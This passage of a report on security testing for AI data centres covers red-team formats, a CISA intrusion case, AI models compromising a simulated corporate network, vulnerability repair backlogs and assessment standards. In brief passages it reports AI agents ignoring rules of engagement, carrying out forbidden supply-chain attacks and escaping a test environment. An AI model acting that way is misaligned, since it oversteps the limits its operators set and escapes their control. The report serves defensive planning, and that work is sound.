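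Few of these weaknesses are specific to banking. An AI data centre also has a help desk, suppliers and administrators with passwords. A spreadsheet of its BMC passwords would be at least as useful to an intruder as a spreadsheet of bank logins. Publishing the findings lets other firms benefit from each test. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* encourages them to look for the same weaknesses in their own systems.

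### Testing one supplier for many customers

If ten banks that use the same cloud company each tested it separately, the company would face ten attacks on the same systems. More likely, each bank would test only its own side, and nobody would test the part they share. The EU rules therefore allow a pooled test, in which several financial firms test a common supplier together. One firm and one authority lead the test, and at least one scenario must target the supplier's underlying systems. Each firm still does its own risk assessment and remains responsible for its own obligations. The supplier's staff can join the control team, while its defenders can be among those who don't know about the test.

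A pooled test comes closer than any other format to testing for common-cause failure in live systems. It could reveal, for instance, that one administrator's account controls the servers of all ten banks. But it covers only the parts of the supplier that the banks' critical functions depend on. A hall of accelerators that the supplier rents to an AI developer would normally be excluded, even if an attacker could reach it from the systems under test.

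AI companies could copy the arrangement by contract. Those that rent from the same provider could commission a single test of its management network and share the cost. They would have less leverage over the provider than banks have, because bank regulators can insist on a test, and small customers would have the least. Rivals may also object to sharing information about their weaknesses, so the lead tester would have to give each customer only the findings that affect it.

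### A three-month attack on a US infrastructure operator

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes in unusual detail a test that an unnamed critical infrastructure organisation requested. The red team started with no inside knowledge and sent tailored emails to 13 people. One recipient opened two malicious files, but a security control the team had not known about stopped the attack.

The team then looked for the organisation's internet-facing machines and found a web server running an old, unpatched service. Someone had already installed a web shell on it, a hidden program that lets an outsider run commands. The shell was probably left over from an earlier search for flaws by outside testers, and the defenders didn't know it was there. The defenders had found and reported the unpatched flaw, but the leadership had made fixing it a low priority.

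The team moved from the web server to a shared drive that held the files of hundreds of users, including 61 private login keys. Two of the accounts it gained this way had full control of hundreds of servers. The team also used a server that managed other machines to reach six sensitive business systems in separate parts of the network. About two weeks after getting in, it had also taken over a domain controller, the computer that manages logins to an organisation's Windows machines. CISA says its red teams often get this far.

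The team had less success against the operational technology. It could alter data that came from the physical equipment but found no path to the equipment's network. In its alert announcing the report, CISA (2024) says the team compromised a human-machine interface, a dashboard for operational technology. Both statements can be true if the dashboard sat outside that network. An intruder might then have been able to mislead the operators but not control the equipment.

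The defenders' performance is harder to judge because the test itself influenced it. CISA considered the web server so dangerous that it formally warned the organisation, and the defenders detected much of the team's activity on Linux machines only after that warning. They took the website off the internet but left the server running, and a week later they declared an incident. Over several weeks they reduced the team's access to a foothold on four machines. The organisation's contacts for the test and the red team then decided that the defenders should stand down and only watch. The access the team gained after that shows how far an unopposed intruder could get, but not whether the defenders would have stopped one.

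The contacts also prevented an outage when the defenders discovered the intrusion on the management server, by confirming that it was part of the test. According to CISA, a real attack would have forced the organisation to shut that server down, which would have seriously affected its business. An AI data centre has similar servers in its management zone, and a test there could show whether the operator can run without one for a day.

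### Exercises in which nobody attacks

In a tabletop exercise, people discuss what they would do in an imagined crisis. NERC's information-sharing centre holds GridEx every two years for the North American electricity industry. It combines a tabletop for executives with a larger exercise in which organisations practise their emergency plans. The latest, GridEx VIII, took place from 18 to 20 November 2025 and involved more than 370 organisations, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). SecurityWeek attributes the growth partly to new, easier ways to take part.

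Developments Today's *War-Gaming the Grid's Worst Day* describes the GridEx scenario, in which a hostile state attacked the grid with drones, gunfire and vandalism during a heat wave and an international sporting event. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC published its lessons from the exercise in March 2026, with recommendations for the industry and governments. No one attacked a working substation, so GridEx provides evidence about plans and communication, but the number of participants doesn't show much about how the grid would hold up.

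A discussion would have missed the web shell in CISA's case because nobody at the organisation knew about it. The weakness behind the Virginia disconnections would have been almost as hard to find through discussion, unless operators from many sites had compared their settings.

Discussion exercises are better than live ones for exploring consequences that no one could responsibly cause on purpose. In its 2024 Cyber Stress Test, the Bank of England had firms work through a disruption to payments. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025), one lesson was that customers may be unable to move wholesale payments to another provider because the services are so complex and specialised. AI companies could work through a similar disruption to their models, asking which customers would get the remaining accelerators if a region went down for a month,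 and whether those customers' software would run on them.

### AI systems as red teamers

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. Its designers, who included the security company SpecterOps, did not plant a route for the models to find. Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). It had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, which would give it control of them. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

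| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without having to break in first.

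Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no real users to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that helped CISA's team. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC also warns that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

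Twelve successes in a row would happen about 7% of the time even if the true success rate were only 80% (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07), so the models may be slightly less reliable than the table suggests. A bigger uncertainty is that every run used the same network, so an operator can't infer from these results how a model would do against the operator's own network.

Results on other tests are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the older of the two successful models on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the most difficult category. An industrial control simulation called "Cooling Tower" is closer to a data centre's physical equipment. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved it in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

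At $168 a run, an operator could repeat a test like Zero Energy every week for under $9,000 a year. Testing a real data centre would cost more, because it is larger and people would have to prepare and supervise the runs. Even so, cheap repetition lets the operator close the first route in and test again for others, and rerun the test whenever the network changes. The operator should check that the agents try different routes, because a dozen runs of one model may all follow the same one.

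An attacker could spend the same $9,000 on one attempt against each of about 50 organisations, and would profit if only a few succeeded. For now, attackers who use commercial models have to get past safeguards and monitoring. The NCSC expects models with downloadable weights to become this capable during 2027, and their users can remove the safeguards. Defenders have some advantages, since they can give their agents network plans and passwords, and their agents don't need to hide. But low-cost testing doesn't reduce the cost of repairs, and the NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours. A yearly test followed by a repair plan months later is far too slow to achieve that on its own.

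AI testers may also ignore the rules of engagement, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI has also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its own cyber tests. The network therefore has to block everything outside the scope, because instructing the agents to stay within it is not enough. The switch that stops the agents has to be on a system they can't reach. Until operators have more experience, they should run AI testers on an isolated copy of the management network and have human testers try the results on the real one.

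### Running such tests in an AI data centre

The formats suit different parts of an AI data centre:

| Format | Well suited to | Poorly suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Covert live test | Staff, suppliers, gateways and the management network | Stopping pumps, or flipping bits in memory that customers share |
| Pooled test of a supplier | Accounts and tools that control many customers' servers | Links between one supplier and another |
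| Tabletop exercise | Loss of a region, rationing of capacity, contact with the grid company | Flaws that no participant knows about |
| AI agents on a copy of the network | Repeated searches for routes between systems | Staff, locks, and hardware that the copy leaves out |

Operators may worry most that a live test will interrupt a long training run. Suppose a test stops a job on 16,000 GPUs that saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart. On average the job loses 15 minutes of work and 10 minutes of restarting, or

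16,000 × 25 / 60 ≈ 6,700 GPU-hours.

At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $13,000. Meta's Llama 3 job, which was about this size, stopped nearly eight times a day, so one more interruption would be tolerable. Corrupted data would be far worse. If a tester accidentally altered the weights and nobody noticed for three days, the operator would have to go back to an older checkpoint and repeat up to 1.15 million GPU-hours, costing up to about $2.3 million. A sensible rule would let testers stop a job with the control team's consent but never write to its weights, checkpoints or training data. They can prove they have write access by leaving a harmless file in an empty folder.

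Staff who are used to frequent interruptions may restart a job after an attack without asking why it stopped. A live test can show whether anyone investigates.

The EU rules forbid testers to interrupt critical functions on purpose, destroy equipment without permission or enter systems outside the scope. The head of the control team can suspend a test that threatens data, equipment or services, and the testers' tools need kill switches tied to the agreed scope and dates. After the test, the testers have to remove their backdoors and delete any passwords they obtained. This cleanup matters because others can use what testers leave behind, as CISA's team probably did when it got in.

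If a test disrupts cooling, a person might not be able to halt it in time, because a rack's water can heat up dangerously in about a minute. Testers should therefore show only that they can log in to the live pump controller, then send the harmful command to an identical controller on a test bench. Defenders can also cause an outage. They might disconnect a whole cluster if they believe the attack is real, so someone who knows about the test must be on call to stop them, as the contacts did in CISA's exercise.

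The EU rules also expect red teams to have experience of physical break-ins. This matters for confidential computing because the TEE.fail attack requires someone to open a server and fit a small circuit board. A tester can check the defences without repeating the attack, by carrying a harmless board of the same size past the guards, opening a spare server that the operator has set aside, and measuring how long anyone takes to react. The tester should carry written authorisation and the phone number of someone who can confirm it immediately, since the guards or the police may treat the entry as a real crime.

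Red-team findings are dangerous in the wrong hands because an attacker could use a good report as a plan. Under the EU rules, only people who need to know learn of the test, most of them refer to it by a code name, and the authority can ask for reports without sensitive details. UK regulators publish combined findings without names. Anonymity would be harder to preserve for AI infrastructure because so few companies run the largest clusters that a description of the hardware might identify the owner. Operators could keep site-specific details private but tell manufacturers about flaws in products that other data centres also use. An operator that tests with another company's AI model should also consider who can read the logs, which may describe all the operator's weaknesses.

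## Whether findings get fixed and risk falls

Telling a manufacturer about a flaw does little good unless the manufacturer fixes it and operators install the fix. A confirmed repair takes five steps: a tester finds the flaw, the tester reports it to someone who can fix it, that person makes a fix, operators install it, and a tester repeats the original attack to check that it no longer works. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, only about a third of flaws (0.8⁵) would end in a confirmed repair. More testing helps with the first and last steps, but the other three depend on other people.

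### Repair times for hardware and firmware

| Weakness | Manufacturer told | Made public | Manufacturer's response | Full repair without new hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (Nvidia) | January 2025 | July 2025 | Advice to turn on ECC, 9 July 2025 | No |
| GPUBreach (Nvidia) | 11 November 2025 | Spring 2026 | Said it might update its advice | Memory no, driver in principle yes |
| GPUThor (Nvidia) | 29 April 2026 | August 2026 | Second notice, 21 August 2026 | No |
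| BMC login bypass (AMI) | Before March 2025 | 11 March 2025 | Fix on the same day | Yes |
| Five TDX 1.5 flaws (Intel) | During a joint review in 2025 | 10 February 2026 | Fixes from September to December 2025 | Yes |
| Root secret in Milan processors (AMD) | 6 January 2026 | May 2026 | Notice in May 2026 | No |
| TEE.fail (Intel and AMD) | By autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Declared out of scope | No |

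Only the AMI and Intel TDX flaws have complete fixes for existing machines, because both were mistakes in code that the manufacturer could replace. The others involve memory cells, circuits or code permanently built into a chip. For those flaws, a manufacturer can only tell customers how to reduce the risk on existing machines. Nvidia took about six months to do so for GPUHammer and just under four for GPUThor.

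Customers then have to act on the advice. OSG warns that a driver update alone does not fully protect against GPUThor, so an operator who updates every driver but never checks the ECC and IOMMU settings may wrongly assume the system is protected. Some customers can't follow the advice because their provider does not let them turn ECC on, as Lin and colleagues found.

BMC updates go through more steps before operators can install them. AMI fixes its general version of the firmware, then each server maker adapts the fix to its own models. Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* found that server makers were still releasing updates weeks after AMI's fix of 11 March 2025. According to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*, many organisations were still exposed when CISA confirmed attacks on 25 June.

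Neither article gives the number of servers that had the update on a given date, and comparable figures for GPU drivers are hard to find. Outsiders can scan the internet for vulnerable BMCs, but a well-run data centre keeps its BMCs off the internet, so a scan would mostly find BMCs with careless owners. Operators know how many of their own servers have the update but rarely publish the figures.

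### AI-found flaws and the repair backlog

Much better data exist for open-source software. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and keeps a public tally. Some of the published flaws are directly relevant to AI infrastructure, such as one in runc, which starts containers, and one in Firecracker, which runs virtual machines (Anthropic, 2026).

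Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the totals for May. The last row subtracts the patched flaws from the reported ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share patched doubled. Some of that backlog is new. More than half of the reports in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings had been with maintainers for about two months or less.

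VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, counts only 217 findings marked fixed in the Glasswing ledger, out of 37,966 that Anthropic says its models have produced, and 15 new fixes since September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) lists the rest of the ledger: 4,866 more findings reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, and over 2,000 that were duplicates or that Anthropic had withdrawn.

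The figures are accurate, but they make repair look slower than it is. Most of the 37,966 are unchecked candidates that nobody has sent to a maintainer, so no maintainer could have fixed them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, points out that Anthropic's total of 629 includes every flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, whatever its status in the ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put that total at 421 in September. By that measure, maintainers had fixed 208 more flaws by November, rather than 15.

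Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, so the sharp rise in duplicates, which Garrity also cites, is weak evidence that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them, which supports Garrity's point better. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as KIberblick notes, and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how people read the numbers.

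Even by Anthropic's figures, repair is a bottleneck. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports but patched only 12% of the flaws. Reporting is slow too. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 reports after this outside review. Some of the confirmed findings were already known, and Anthropic says others are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

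The remaining 3,225 reports went to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report. That leaves the maintainers to do the checking. According to VulnCheck, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and left nine undecided. Among flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. A maintainer who can't trust the ratings has to read every report to find the urgent ones.

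The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reported in May that serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. At that point, 75 of 530 flaws had a patch. The two-week average probably covers only those 75, which would leave out the flaws that take longer to patch.

Companies with paid staff and control of their own code did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and Anthropic reports that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Hardware manufacturers also have paid staff, but AMI, unlike a browser company, can't install its own updates. Anthropic also acknowledges that a released patch may not be widely installed, so even the 629 reached only the third step.

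### Measuring the effect on breaches and outages

A confirmed repair is still only indirect evidence that risk has fallen. CBEST's published findings, CISA's infrastructure exercise and Google's reviews of TDX all describe weaknesses, but none compares later breaches or outages at tested organisations with those at similar untested ones.

Simply comparing organisations that commission red teams with those that don't would be misleading. Those that do tend to be large, rich and heavily regulated. They can afford better defences, which would make testing look effective even if it did nothing, but they also attract more attackers and notice more break-ins, which would have the opposite effect. Some commission a test just after a breach. Because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one, they would seem to improve even without the test.

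A regulator that meant to test every firm within two years could remove these differences by choosing at random which firms go first, then comparing incidents in the two groups before the second group is tested. But serious incidents are rare, so the groups would have to be large. If 10% of firms had one each year and testing cut that to 5%, the regulator would need about 430 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a handful of companies run the largest AI clusters. They could instead randomize the order in which their own sites are tested, and use an outcome that doesn't require waiting for a real attack. For example, a second red team that doesn't know which sites were tested first could try to reach the same target at all of them.

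The EU rules for financial firms allow a rougher comparison. Payment companies that handled just over €150 billion in each of two years normally have to take a test, while those that handled just under that amount may not have to. The two groups should otherwise be similar, but they probably include too few companies to support a clear conclusion.

All these designs would miss much of the benefit for systemic risk. When testers find a flaw in AMI's firmware, the fix also goes to companies that never commissioned a test, so the untested group becomes safer too and the comparison shows little difference. To measure this benefit, researchers could list widely used firmware products, choose at random which ones get an expert review, and track attacks and outages across all of them for several years. Counting known flaws instead would be misleading, because a review raises that number even as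 it makes the product safer.

### The charge of security theatre

Critics call some red teaming security theatre because it reassures people without protecting them. An operator can choose an easy target and advertise passing the test, or fail it and leave the problems unfixed. Majumdar and colleagues note that there is no agreement on what AI red teaming should cover or how to judge it, and that this has raised concerns that it is sometimes mostly for show. The record in UK finance supports this criticism somewhat, since regulators keep finding the same basic weaknesses after more than a decade of tests.

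Majumdar and colleagues still defend red teaming, provided the organisation tracks each problem, ranks it by risk, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused a new one. Without those steps, they write, it is "merely a performative exercise". They don't expect every problem to be fixed, because they think knowing how a system could fail is valuable in itself. A demonstration can also persuade people when a list of problems has not. In CISA's exercise, for example, leaders would have found it harder to keep putting off the web server's repair after the red team got in through it.

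This defence is reasonable, but it could excuse any failure, because anyone using it can always reply that the organisation didn't follow up properly. Regulators and customers rely partly on that follow-up, which is fairly easy to check by retrying last year's successful attacks.

### Whether to publish exploits

Researchers usually keep a new flaw private for 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). This deadline pressures manufacturers that would otherwise postpone the repair. Publishing a working exploit adds to the pressure, because customers can run the attack on their own machines and complain. It also lets outsiders check the researchers' claims. Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details.

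The danger is greatest while customers are waiting for a fix. Lee reported in *AMI BMC Flaw*, just after AMI's disclosure, that a full technical explanation and a working demonstration were already available. For weeks, attackers could read how to break into servers whose owners had no patch to install.

When hardware can't be fixed, a disclosure deadline can still get users warned. Lin and colleagues planned to release GPUThor's code 200 days after they notified Nvidia. That is long enough to write a notice and change settings, but the affected cards will stay vulnerable for as long as people use them. The team also privately warned Google, Microsoft and AWS. Smaller companies that rent out these cards apparently had to wait for the public notice in August, less than three months before the planned release.

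A compromise would be to publish a tool that only looks for bit flips, so that operators could test their cards, and withhold the steps that turn a flip into a takeover. Withholding them would gain little in this case, because the code for GPUBreach's takeover is already public and a skilled attacker could combine it with the published description of GPUThor. The compromise would make more sense for the first attack of a new kind.

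Anthropic's ledger does something similar for claims about flaws. Before revealing a finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw to attackers, but once the description is public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the description hasn't changed. This proves what Anthropic had written down when it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real.

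Rules against publishing could also discourage people from looking for vulnerabilities, because the published paper is most of the reward for university researchers. Google paid Lin and colleagues $600 for GPUBreach, and NVIDIA's disclosure programme offers no bounties.

### Better measures than the number of findings

The number of findings goes up when testers work harder, when they lower their standards or when a product gets worse, so it shows very little about risk. These measures are closer to what an operator or regulator wants to know:

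| Measure | Sign that systemic risk is falling |
|---|---|
| Services lost to one fault | The same kind of failure stops fewer services than it used to |
| Recovery time | Those services come back sooner |
| Time until nearly every machine has a fix | The slowest machines catch up sooner |
| Old attacks that still work | A retest succeeds less often |

The total downtime from a fault is the number of services it stops multiplied by how long they stay down. A fault that stops ten services for 14 hours causes 140 service-hours of downtime. The operator can reduce that to 20 without finding a new flaw in any product, by separating the services so that only five stop and rehearsing the restart until it takes four hours.

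The third measure concerns the last machines to be updated, because averages can hide them. Suppose 10,000 servers have a firmware bug and the operator updates 95% of them. If the bug makes servers crash, it can now take down at most 500 instead of all 10,000. But if it lets an intruder in, the intruder can still enter through any of those 500 and may be able to reach the other servers from there. The risk of a break-in may hardly fall until the operator has updated or isolated the last few.

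Operators can manipulate all four measures, for instance by rehearsing only easy failures. Large shared failures are also rare, so a year without one is weak evidence that risk has fallen. An operator can get more regular evidence by rehearsing the loss of the same region every year, without telling most staff the date, and recording how many services stop and for how long.

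## What a full-stack security assessment needs to include

An operator has to decide what to test and which attackers to prepare for before it can rehearse an outage or repeat last year's attacks. Several organisations have published guidance on securing AI data centres since 2024, but each document leaves out part of the infrastructure or recommends little adversarial testing. An operator can build a full assessment by combining these documents and filling the gaps with methods from banking, hardware research and disaster recovery.

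### Five security levels

Much of this guidance builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024) defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) with help from 32 experts. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Testing that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | External reviews and bug bounties |
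| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Continual penetration tests, including of buildings, and an elite outside red team that can see designs and code |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | Attempts to steal the weights, and testers with experience of intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies on their highest-priority operations | A search for unknown flaws in critical components |

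RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A red team should check that the layers are independent, because eight layers that rely on the same administrator's login could all fail together.

The upper levels are the least certain. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

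The levels cover only the theft of weights, so an operator could reach a high level without testing whether an attacker can stop its cooling or alter a model's answers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to research ideas, which are harder to protect because someone can leak them in a short conversation.

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a standard for the top security level. The draft assumes an opponent with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep the most capable models on a network with no outside connections, inside "weight enclaves" that run only approved code. It covers sabotage as well as theft, and includes buildings, staff and suppliers.

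The draft requires two kinds of test relevant here. Buyers examine a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Operators regularly try to get data out of the network. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so later versions may add more tests. A company with a public chatbot couldn't follow it as written, because the chatbot has to be online.

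### Where the other documents stop

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson covers the computers but not the facility, suppliers or staff around them. It recommends "rigorous testing" from the earliest stages of development but does not call for penetration tests or red teaming.

NIST's guidance for supercomputers, on which that draft builds, has a similar gap. The 2025 draft of *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) lists 287 controls from NIST's "moderate" baseline, a standard set for systems whose failure would do serious but not severe harm, and adds one more. The list includes vulnerability scanning but not penetration testing, which NIST includes only in its "high" baseline. The draft also notes that a system with several tenants may need its own version of the overlay. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same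 baseline.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) recommends starting from the high baseline instead, which would bring in penetration testing. It found that widely used security standards were not designed with AI training in mind. For example, many rely on inspecting traffic entering or leaving a site, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between accelerators inside the site. The analysis assumes a site with one owner and one tenant, so it doesn't settle how to test a shared site.

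The think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which focuses on attacks by states. The report highlights hardware tampering, theft of model weights, and side channels (signals such as power use or radio emissions that reveal what a chip is doing).

| Document | Scope | Attackers assumed | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Theft of model weights | Amateurs to leading states, by level | From SL2 upwards |
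| Thiergart and colleagues | Isolated AI sites, including buildings, staff and suppliers | Leading states | Accelerator samples and attempts to extract data |
| Guo and Tomlinson | Computing environment | Criminals, insiders and states | No specific requirement |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 draft | Supercomputers | No particular attacker | Vulnerability scans only |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Training sites with one tenant | States and insiders | Through the high baseline |
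| IAPS | Design, construction and operation of AI data centres | Mainly states | Not among its four recommendations |

Two industry documents partly cover shared hardware and independent testing. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, the European standards body ETSI wants platforms to isolate tenants that share accelerators and to be able to resume training after an attack. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises AI providers to hire independent assessors and include adversarial testing "where applicable", which lets companies decide whether the testing applies to them.

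### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with what the Act calls "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing of the model and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 explicitly requires testing only for the model, so a developer could red-team its chatbot thoroughly and rely on policies and audits for the hardware. The article also places these duties on the model's developer, which often rents its computers and would then need the cloud company's agreement to have the BMCs tested.

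The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Signatories set a goal of protecting against at least outside criminals and insiders. The code's measures include red teaming of network and physical security, though companies may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. Most of the detailed measures aim to prevent theft of unreleased model weights, so a company could follow them without testing its cooling controls.

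Neither Article 55 nor the code covers clusters that run only small models, so an assessment of systemic risk in the financial sense has to start with the services that depend on a cluster.

### Services, attackers and dependencies

A full-stack assessment can follow this order:

1. List the services and assets at stake.
2. Choose the attackers to prepare for.
3. Map what each service depends on.
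4. Test each layer.
5. Test routes that cross layers.
6. Test detection and recovery.
7. Collect evidence from suppliers.
8. Repair, retest and share the results.

The list of assets should include what tenants and model owners could lose, as well as what the operator could lose. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" among the three. Tenants want their data kept private, model owners want their weights kept safe, and the operator wants protection from malicious code that either might run. An operator that pays for the assessment may be tempted to test only for threats to itself.

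Some assets need protection from both loss and theft. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is used to restart a training run but is also a portable copy of the model. Extra backups make recovery easier but give a thief more places to steal the model from, so the asset list should record every copy.

RAND's levels are a convenient way to choose which attackers to test against, and the choice can differ between assets. A small company's public model may need little protection from theft but a lot from outages. Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents as insiders. After OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026, it makes sense to include a scenario that starts with an agent misusing its legitimate access.

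To map dependencies, the operator records which hardware, firmware version, login system, management server, cooling loop and power supply each service uses. For each part, it then counts how many services would stop if that part failed. The parts with the highest counts are usually the first to test, though a part that affects few services may deserve priority if it is easy to attack or slow to replace.

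The map should extend beyond the site. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft links data centres in different places so they can train one model together, which creates connections that attackers could target. The operator should also compare the map with actual network traffic, because staff may not know about every connection.

### Tests for each layer

| Layer | Question | Method | Evidence of passing | Main blind spot |
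|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and serving software | Can one user read or change another's answers, or block the service? | Penetration test, costly requests, and fault injection on a test server | Attacks fail, and the software detects damaged data before using it | Later software updates |
| Tenant isolation | Can a tenant reach the host or another tenant? | Red team with an ordinary rented account | An escape from a container reaches only that tenant's virtual machine | Flaws nobody has discovered |
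| Accelerators and memory | Can a program flip bits or read leftover data? | Settings check on every card, attacks on a sample | Protections are on, attacks fail and error counts trigger alarms | Better attacks, or memory types missing from the sample |
| Firmware and BMCs | Can an intruder take control and survive a reinstallation? | Expert review and tests on a spare server | The BMC resists attack, and a clean installation removes a harmless test implant | Flaws in firmware the reviewers couldn't see |
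| Networks and storage | Can someone copy or alter a model? | Attempts to export a dummy file and load an altered one | The network stops the export in time, and servers reject the altered file | Copies missing from the asset list |
| Power and cooling | Can false commands stop or damage equipment? | Login attempts on the live system, harmful commands on a bench | Safety devices work even when the controller is hostile | Behaviour missing from the bench |
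| Staff and building | Can an outsider talk or walk their way in? | Covert calls and visits | Staff refuse access and report the attempt | Patient or bribed insiders |
| Suppliers | Could a shared or tampered part cause harm? | Inspection of samples and review of test reports | Parts are genuine, and reports cover the exact version in use | Changes hidden inside a chip |

The operator should record the version, settings and attack that the team tested for each result, so that it knows when a change calls for a new test.

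The export test shows how a tester can turn a vague requirement into a measurement. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that a thief would need too long to copy a model even if nobody noticed. If the model takes up S bits and the limit is r bits per second, copying it takes at least

T = S / r.

A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits) in about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, the copy would take 185 days, or about 46 days if the thief first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size.

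Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled on a limit for outgoing data. Some of RAND's experts considered such a limit extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought it would fail to stop theft and badly disrupt legitimate work. A red team can help show whether a limit would stop theft by sending out a dummy file the size of the model and measuring how much escapes before someone intervenes. The operator can then measure how much data its normal work needs to send, which for a busy public service may be more than a strict limit allows.

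Current chips cannot meet some of the requirements. Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator to protect its own memory even if the host is hostile, but report that Nvidia's Blackwell depends on the host processor's protections for this. Their proposed standard also covers physical attacks, which manufacturers often exclude.

### Routes between layers, detection and recovery

For a cross-layer test, the operator gives the red team a starting point in one layer and a goal in another. One team might start with a tenant's account and try to reach the cooling controls. Another might start with a supplier's maintenance login and try to alter a checkpoint.

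The team should also try combinations of permitted actions. Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which operations that are harmless separately can together leak a model's weights, even if the computer correctly approves each one.

To test detection, the team records when the first useful alert appears and when someone acts on it. These times can be far apart, as OpenAI's missed warnings showed. A team that attacks only from outside would learn little about whether defenders can see traffic between accelerators.

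Defenders may hesitate to stop a training job because of the cost, so the exercise should test whether the person on duty knows who can authorise a shutdown and can reach them at night. Guo and Tomlinson recommend human approval for critical actions, such as releasing a model to customers. A tester can check this by submitting a harmless but unapproved model and seeing whether a person or an automatic process releases it.

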